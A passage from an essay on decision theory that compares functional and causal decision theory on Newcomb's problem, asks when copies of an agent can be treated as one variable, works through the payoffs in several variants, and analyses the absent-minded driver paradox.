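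- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps
- the network already gives the right answers

The last assumption limits the theorem to systems that already give the same answers, so it doesn't make a stone equivalent to a calculator. The theorem implies that unrestricted maps can't reveal how these systems arrive at their answers.

The experiments on untrained language models went beyond that assumption. In one task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. A much more restricted linear map came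 close to a perfect match only once the model could do the task.

In each test, the researchers use a map to translate the network's internal state into new variables, change some of them, and translate the result back. A flexible enough map can put the network into whatever state produces the right name, and so supply an ability that the network lacks.

The maps failed, however, when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in training. That suggests requiring the map to be fixed before it is tested on new cases, a restriction that doesn't depend on decision theory. Someone who searched economic statistics afterwards could probably find a series that matched an agent's past choices, but the series would be unlikely to match the agent's next ones.

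Limiting the complexity of the map would be less useful. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. Such a limit also couldn't exclude the gene but keep the simulation, because the map from gene to choice and the map from printout to choice each have only two entries. The gene and the simulation differ only on new inputs. If we fix both maps under the usual prizes and then put $2,000,000 in the transparent box, only the simulation's map still works.

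### A box around both copies and their code

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, John Wentworth proposes that a summary of a system is valid if the low-level details of the system's different parts are independent once we know the high-level variables. For example, astronomers can treat distant stars as points because, given each star's mass, momentum and position, the motion of the plasma in one star carries almost no information about the plasma in another.

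Two copies of a program don't meet this condition if we summarise them separately. Each summary keeps the agent's goal and its output for each input but leaves out the details of the calculation, which are the same in both copies. Wentworth compares the copies to two organisms of one species, whose genomes contain information about each other. He solves the problem by drawing a single box around both copies and their source code and treating the contents as one agent.

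A chance match between two systems would not be a reason to treat them as one variable, since two independent dice sometimes show the same number. Summarizing the two systems separately fails only if their details correlate systematically.

This reasoning doesn't force us to merge S and A, though it seems to provide the neutral criterion that FDT needs, since it doesn't refer to payoffs or to the choice the agent should make. Knowing D removes the correlation between S and A, so a modeller can meet Wentworth's condition by keeping the code as its own high-level variable, with two separate outputs below it. This summary is less compact but still valid, and it lets CDT continue to set A alone.

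The condition doesn't exclude the gene either. If the high-level model leaves the gene out, the agent's choice and the predictor's genetic test remain correlated, and the same reasoning would put both in one box. Wentworth also requires that the contents of the box actually maximise something, so drawing a box around every running copy of a random script doesn't make it an agent. A genetic test doesn't maximise anything, so this requirement might exclude it.

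But whether a pair of copies maximises its payoff depends on what else it could have done. One-boxing code earns the maximum if the pair can choose only matched outputs, but neither program does if the pair can choose any combination, as a coalition could. Wentworth notices something similar in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is optimal under a different set of "possible choices" from the one game theorists usually consider. Under his approach, the modeller would define what counts as optimal before checking whether the abstraction is valid. The modeller would therefore have to decide whether to allow mismatched settings before the criterion could help.

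Wentworth himself worries that the details left out of the separate summaries may be irrelevant to an agent who cares only about the outcome, since the outcome depends on what the copies output, not on how they calculate it. He suggests that an agent who doesn't yet know its own output could use the known match in the details to infer a match in the outputs. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument from the two calculators, but Wentworth finds his own suggestion "hand-wavy". He also admits that he doesn't yet see why this kind of validity should matter, and calls that "kind of embarrassing".

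His other doubt is about programs that do the same thing without a common origin, such as calculators that humans and aliens build independently. If their inner workings are unrelated, his condition gives no reason to put them in one box, although FDT links them. Wentworth defers to the researcher Abram Demski, who has argued that what matters is whether two agents' behaviour correlates for a reason, not whether they happen to have the same code. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the theory narrower than one that covers a function "wherever it is computed".

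### Pragmatic FDT

Under Pragmatic FDT, a July 2026 variant of functional decision theory, an agent may treat another process as equivalent to its own decision-making if it can find a correspondence between the two, test it and gain from using it. This variant drops the attempt to define when two computations are the same.

Two functions f and g correspond if there is a reversible relabelling of inputs, α, and a reversible relabelling of outputs, β, such that

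g(α(x)) = β(f(x))

for every input x that matters. For MacAskill's calculators, α leaves the inputs as they are and β reverses the sign. The correspondence can also be partial. Two thermostats with entirely different circuits may both turn the heating on below the chosen temperature, and sometimes that is all an agent needs to know.

The agent then decides as follows:

1. Work out what CDT recommends, and its expected payoff.
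2. Look for processes elsewhere in the world that probably correspond to its own decision-making.
3. For each one, find the policy with the highest expected payoff, supposing that the other process would follow the same policy. Weight this payoff by the probability that the correspondence is real, and use the ordinary causal payoff for the remaining probability.
4. Adopt the best of these policies if it beats CDT's recommendation. Otherwise, do what CDT recommends.

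In Newcomb's problem, let q be the probability that the correspondence is real, and let p be the probability that the causal calculation gives to a full box. CDT's two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000. One-boxing is therefore better if

q × (1 − p) > 0.001.

An agent that starts out expecting an empty box will one-box if it thinks there is even a 0.2 per cent chance that the predictor is running a copy of it. Oddly, an agent that starts out more than 99.9 per cent sure that the box is full will two-box even if it is certain that the predictor is running a copy.

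An agent needs no special theory to find a correspondence. It can compare the two programs, or run them on a wide range of inputs and look for one on which they differ. It can also test a predictor with randomised trials to find out whether her predictions track the agent's decision-making or only something correlated with it. The requirement that the agent be able to gain from the correspondence also rules out the US economy as an instance of the agent's algorithm. Perhaps some mapping connects the economy to the agent's brain, but nobody has found one that an agent could use.

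| How the predictor makes the forecast | Does the forecast follow if we change the prizes? | What pragmatic FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the agent's nationality | no | two-box |
| Tests for a gene | no | two-box |
| Relies on shrewd human judgement | to some extent | usually two-box |
| Simulates the agent | yes | one-box |
| Simulates an agent that can recognise a simulation | yes | one-box if simulated, two-box if real |

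The nationality case comes from MacAskill. Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality alone. The agent's policy can't change its nationality, so it should take both boxes. A Scot who does so gets $1,001,000, the best result, because the predictor expects Scots to one-box. The agent in the last row gets the same amount by following a single policy that gives different outputs for different inputs.

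In the gene case, the gene and the choice go together 99.9 per cent of the time. Pragmatic FDT still recommends two-boxing, on the grounds that we would need to see the gene change with the agent's decision. This standard is fair only if we also apply it to the simulation, which passes only if the change comes before the forecast, as with an early commitment. An ordinary experiment can therefore distinguish the simulator from the gene, and anyone can accept the result without accepting FDT.

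Pragmatic FDT sorts the cases better than the other proposals. But the recommendation to one-box comes from the third step, where the agent evaluates a policy by supposing that the simulation would follow it too, and not from the sorting. A two-boxer can agree that the predictor ran an exact copy of her algorithm and still refuse to suppose that the copy's output would have been different if she had chosen differently.

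### Sharp switches

MacAskill also objects that a tiny physical change can reverse FDT's advice. Suppose a physical process both makes people inclined to one-box and puts the money in the box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation, like the smoking lesion, and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose an onlooker inspects the process and puts the money in herself. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters will want to one-box, since somebody is now making a prediction. He then imagines a long series of cases in which the process gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would have to switch the advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

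The onlooker is the easier case because, if she only reads off the state of the process, her forecast won't change when the prizes do, and FDT's supporters can recommend two-boxing both times. Pragmatic FDT allows the advice to switch in the gradual series, from two-boxing to one-boxing when a usable correspondence appears, and back when the agent becomes able to recognise a simulation.

Any theory that compares expected payoffs will switch its advice somewhere, which is not a fault in itself. Normally the two acts have the same expected payoff at that point, so a small error about where it falls matters little. But if FDT sorts predictors into those that run the agent's algorithm and those that don't, the expected payoffs jump at the switch. One small change to an accurate predictor takes one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to nearly $1,000,000 better.

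Weighting by q removes that jump if q rises gradually, but then the advice about the shrewd human looks wrong. An agent that expects an empty box would need only a 0.1 per cent chance that her forecast really follows its decision-making to favour one-boxing, and a 1 per cent chance is ten times that. Pragmatic FDT can avoid this by discarding correspondences that are not "likely" before it weighs them, as its second step allows. It would then need a cut-off for "likely", and the values would jump at that cut-off instead.

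### Copies that are only 99 per cent accurate

A real predictor would make mistakes. Suppose she runs the agent's code for 98 per cent of her forecasts and tosses a fair coin for the rest. Half of the coin tosses will be right, so she is 99 per cent accurate. S and A will therefore differ in one run out of a hundred, without any fault or intervention. The two-valued merged variable can't represent those runs. If M = 1 means that the algorithm one-boxes, the merged model predicts a full box whenever M = 1, which will sometimes be false.

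The modeller could make the equation for the box probabilistic, so that the box is full with probability 0.99 if M = 1 and 0.01 if M = 2. This fits everything anyone will observe, but M now stands only for the agent's output, not the simulation's. The model also gets interventions wrong. If the code one-boxes and a cosmic ray makes the agent take both boxes, the box will still be full with probability 0.99, but the model gives a probability of 0.01.

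Choosing by correlation doesn't require an exact match. Let r be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose that it is the same whichever act the agent chooses. If we treat the forecast as varying with the act, the expected payoffs are:

- one-boxing: r × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better if (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which gives Lewis's threshold of 50.05 per cent.

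| Accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The threshold is only 50.05 per cent because the million is a thousand times the smaller prize. A predictor would reach that accuracy by running the agent's code for one forecast in a thousand and tossing a coin for the other 999. FDT gives the same threshold for this predictor, since it can treat the one forecast in a thousand as a copy and the coin tosses as independent of the agent.

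FDT differs from reasoning by correlation when a predictor is as accurate as a simulation but never runs the agent's code. MacAskill points out that most predictors would be like this. One might rely on the agent's past choices, while another might paint the transparent box green, knowing that the agent will struggle to leave behind a box in its favourite colour. If FDT counts only exact copies as instances of the same algorithm, it recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

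Counting similar algorithms as well would include more predictors, but it would make FDT harder to apply. Suppose the predictor's program gives the same answer as the agent's on 99 out of 100 decision problems. Each program has one definite output on Newcomb's problem, but to apply FDT we need to know what the predictor's program would output if the agent's function returned something else. If the predictor runs an exact copy, FDT's supporters can say that its output would change too, because a function can't differ from itself. The 99 per cent figure doesn't settle the matter for a similar program, because it describes how often the actual outputs agree.

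Standard logic doesn't settle it either. If the agent's program in fact returns 1, then "if it returned 2, the similar program would return 2" is vacuously true, and so is "if it returned 2, the similar program would return 1". In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, the pseudonymous writer jessicata (2026) argues that the difficulty is philosophical and not just technical, because there are no facts about what would follow if a program returned an output that it doesn't return. She concludes that nobody can make FDT precise. MacAskill is more hopeful that a lot of work could produce an account, but until then he regards FDT as more "a promissory note" than a decision theory.

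An agent that chooses by correlation needs neither such an account nor a definition of sameness. It only has to estimate how often the forecast matches its choice. But the same kind of estimate also leads it to one-box when the predictor tests for a gene. If the gene matches the choice 99.9 per cent of the time, the agent calculates that one-boxing is worth $999,000 and two-boxing $2,000, even though its choice cannot change its genes.

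## Can an agent reach the same choice without merging the copies?

An agent can one-box for ordinary causal reasons if it doesn't know which copy it is. As Neal argued, an agent that sees two boxes may be the simulation, whose output causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. Under this reasoning, the model still includes settings where the agent and the simulation choose differently.

### An agent that may be the simulation

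Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out the case of an agent that thinks it equally likely to be either copy. If it is the simulation, choosing one box instead of two makes the real agent $1,000,000 richer. If it is the real agent, the same choice costs $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

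The odds don't need to be even. One-boxing is better whenever the agent's probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

In both cases the agent changes one copy's output and leaves the other's alone. Its expected gain is half of the $999,000 it would get by setting S and A together, because it makes only one of the two changes and doesn't know which. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with theories like FDT, in which the agent influences both its act and the prediction.

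A forum essay, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, makes a similar argument. A commenter on it points out that CDT can treat the copies as two people making separate decisions, which will probably be alike. The commenter also compares the agent's uncertainty to that of someone who knows she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. That uncertainty causes no trouble for CDT.

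The argument also works when both boxes are transparent and the predictor shows the simulation a full box. An agent that sees a full box and expects to take only that box could be either copy. If it is the simulation, taking both boxes would leave the real agent with an empty box and only $1,000, so one-boxing is worth $999,000 more. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. If both are equally likely, one-boxing gains $499,000 on average. An agent that sees an empty box knows that it is real and can take the $1,000. CDT therefore gives the same policy as FDT, "one-box only if the box is full", without a merged policy or a logical node.

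### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If simulations aren't conscious, a person at the boxes can apparently rule out being one by noticing that she is conscious. A program can't do this, because the same code run on the same input gives the same result in both runs. But any visible difference between the copies defeats the argument. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. A twin who looks down knows which twin she is, so under CDT she should defect.

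The simulation must also want the real agent to be rich. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes this and concedes that the argument may fail here, though a designer would probably want to build an agent that way. A simulation that wanted money for itself would have no reason to make a choice that fills a box it will never open. Each twin has its own winnings, so uncertainty about which twin it is doesn't lead an agent to cooperate unless it cares about one particular twin's winnings whichever twin it turns out to be.

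Finally, the predictor has to simulate the agent, not merely infer its choice from other evidence. The forum essay claims that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator, because an agent could make its choice unpredictable by using any internal process that the predictor can't follow. That may be true of an agent trying to escape prediction, but most people don't try to make their choices unpredictable.

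Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction, however the predictor produced it. If behaviour determines what counts as "me", a prediction that always matches my act may qualify. But a gene that always matches the agent's choice would then qualify too. Cooper and colleagues leave open how the match comes about. They evaluate policies as EDT does, and acknowledge that this standard favours one-boxing if the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, whereas CDT would advise the agent at any time after birth not to commit to one-boxing. For predictors who don't simulate the agent, the modeller therefore still has to decide which correlations count, just as when merging variables.

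### How much can uncertainty about location replace?

Suppose the predictor is right only 75 per cent of the time because she tosses a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box according to the simulation's choice. The agent's code therefore runs once on heads and twice on tails.

The agent can assign probabilities here in two well-known ways, both from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a coin toss decides whether someone wakes once or twice. *Thirding* gives equal weight to each of the three possible runs, so the agent thinks it has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation. *Halving* keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and divides it equally between the two runs that follow tails, which makes the chance 1/4. Both lead CDT to one-box against this predictor.

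Thirding gives the more general result. A policy is stable, or "ratifiable" in philosophers' terms, if a CDT agent that expects to follow it never has a reason to depart from it. A policy can include randomising, such as one-boxing with probability 0.9. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with suitable beliefs of the thirding kind, a policy is stable exactly when no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the average payoff, calculated before the story begins. The policy with the highest average payoff is therefore always stable.

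Worse policies can also be stable. Suppose a committee funds a project worth $1,000 only if both copies of a program vote yes, and each yes vote costs $10. If both copies expect to vote no, changing one vote costs $10 and achieves nothing, so voting no is stable. Voting yes is also stable and is worth $980. An agent that merged the two votes would compare only "both yes" with "both no" and choose yes. A CDT agent doesn't gain this ability to coordinate by being unsure which copy it is.

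The result also covers processes that resemble the agent without being exact copies. In the paper's main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

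1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would do this if she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority's choice with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore suppose that her reasoning runs seven times, six of them in Theodora's head.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her average payoff | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | yes |
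| about 0.88 | 2.19 | yes |

The last policy is the best one available and the middle one is the worst. CDT accepts all three.

Exact models of this kind exist only for certain polynomials, but Cooper and colleagues have a second method that assigns the weights directly and works whenever the other process depends smoothly on the agent's policy. They also prove that if the other process can jump suddenly in response to a tiny change in the agent's policy, there are problems in which CDT can't endorse the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about location. Beliefs are reasonable in this sense if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that never arises.

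The other limit is more about mismatched copies. An agent may pay $1 to open one of two boxes, or decline. A predictor has already simulated the agent and put $3 in whichever box the simulation did not open. If the simulation declined, the predictor put the money in a random box.

If the two copies can randomise independently, the best policy is to open a box at random, which earns 50 cents on average. CDT with thirding recommends this policy. The agent makes money only when the copies open different boxes, so a model that merged their outputs into one variable would leave out every profitable run, although a model that merged their policies would not.

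Now suppose that the copies' random choices always come out the same. Opening a box then always loses $1, so the best policy is to decline. But CDT can't endorse declining, because an agent that expects both copies to decline thinks that the real agent could open a box alone and gain 50 cents on average. In this version, the copies never choose differently. An agent that treats the two outputs as one variable therefore does better here, and being uncertain about which copy it is doesn't let a CDT agent do as well.

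### The absent-minded driver

A driver with a poor memory can stand in for the two copies. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced this example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. The driver plans his trip home before setting out. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that his two decisions are correlated only because of his imperfect memory.

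If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

He sets off with this plan and comes to an intersection. He reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three out of every five visits are to the first. He therefore assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first.

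Suppose he takes his choice at the other intersection as fixed by the plan. Reaching the second intersection is then worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and his options are:

- exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Any mixture of the two is also worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan is always stable in this sense.

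Now suppose he thinks that whatever he decides here will govern both intersections, but he keeps the belief of 3/5. His expected payoff becomes

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8. The original plan scores 1.6, so he switches. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 throughout averages only 1, which is worse than the original plan's 4/3. The only plan he wouldn't abandon by this reasoning is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

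The mistake is double counting. The belief of 3/5 comes from counting visits, so a trip that passes two intersections counts twice, which is why the plan looks worth 1.6 on the road and only 1.33 in the bar. Counting such a trip twice is correct if the driver changes only his present choice, because the trip gives him two separate occasions to make a change. But if he changes both choices at once, he counts the whole improvement twice, once at each intersection.

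The driver can instead count each trip once, as halving does. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, shows that if he also assumes he will choose alike at both intersections, he recovers the formula he used at the bar, 4p − 3p², and still continues with probability 2/3. But halving leads him to abandon this plan if he holds his other choice fixed. Under the plan, halving gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first intersection, so continuing looks worth 1.67 and exiting 1.33, and he drives to the motel.

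### What does the driver control?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one intersection can determine his action only there. He will reason the same way at the other intersection, but he can't control what he does there from where he is. This is the causal decision theorist's view of the two copies, and it resembles the young Binmore's "I am just me".

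Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They find the assumption plausible but not necessary. Since the circumstances at the two intersections are identical, they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make the driver regard a change of mind as a one-off. FDT's defenders ask much the same question about CDT.

They also object to treating the driver as two independent agents, which Itzhak Gilboa recommends in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*. In Gilboa's game, the two agents are equally likely to reach the highway first. One agent could always exit and the other always continue, for an average payoff of 2. A forgetful driver can't do that, because he can't follow different rules at intersections he can't tell apart. The game also has a symmetric solution, the 2/3 plan, but to single it out we have to require both agents to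 follow the same policy.

Schwarz has a different objection to holding the other choice fixed. If every option is worth 1.6, the best plan is stable because the driver has no reason to leave it, but he has no particular reason to follow it either. Schwarz therefore asks why the driver should be so sure that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies both sound ways of reasoning, CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halving, as solution concepts for games with forgetful players.

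### Correcting once

The same pairings matter in Newcomb's problem if the predictor only sometimes runs a simulation. Suppose she simulates the agent with probability t and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. On average, one-boxing gains t × $1,000,000 − $1,000 over two-boxing, so it is the better policy if t is above 0.1 per cent. The next table shows the threshold under each way of reasoning and what each implies for the driver who set out with the 2/3 plan.

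| How the agent counts | What it supposes its choice changes | Driver continues with probability | One-box if t is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run separately (thirding) | this run only | 2/3 (all options equal) | 0.1% |
| Each run separately (thirding) | every run | 1/3 | 0.05% |
| Each history once (halving) | this run only | 1 | 0.2% |
| Each history once (halving) | every run | 2/3 | 0.1% |

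The first and last rows are correct. An agent can account for its copies in its beliefs about where it is, by giving extra weight to histories in which it runs more than once, or in its choice, by supposing that all the runs change together. The agent in the second row does both. If the predictor simulates in 7 cases out of 10,000, it will one-box, even though one-boxing yields $300 less on average than two-boxing. The agent in the third row does neither, and it two-boxes against some predictors who simulate often enough to make one-boxing worthwhile.

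Whether a modeller may merge the copies therefore depends partly on how the agent counts them when assigning probabilities. The modeller can merge S and A only if the probabilities count each history once. If the agent has already raised its probability of being in a history with a simulation because its code runs twice there, the modeller has to keep S and A separate.
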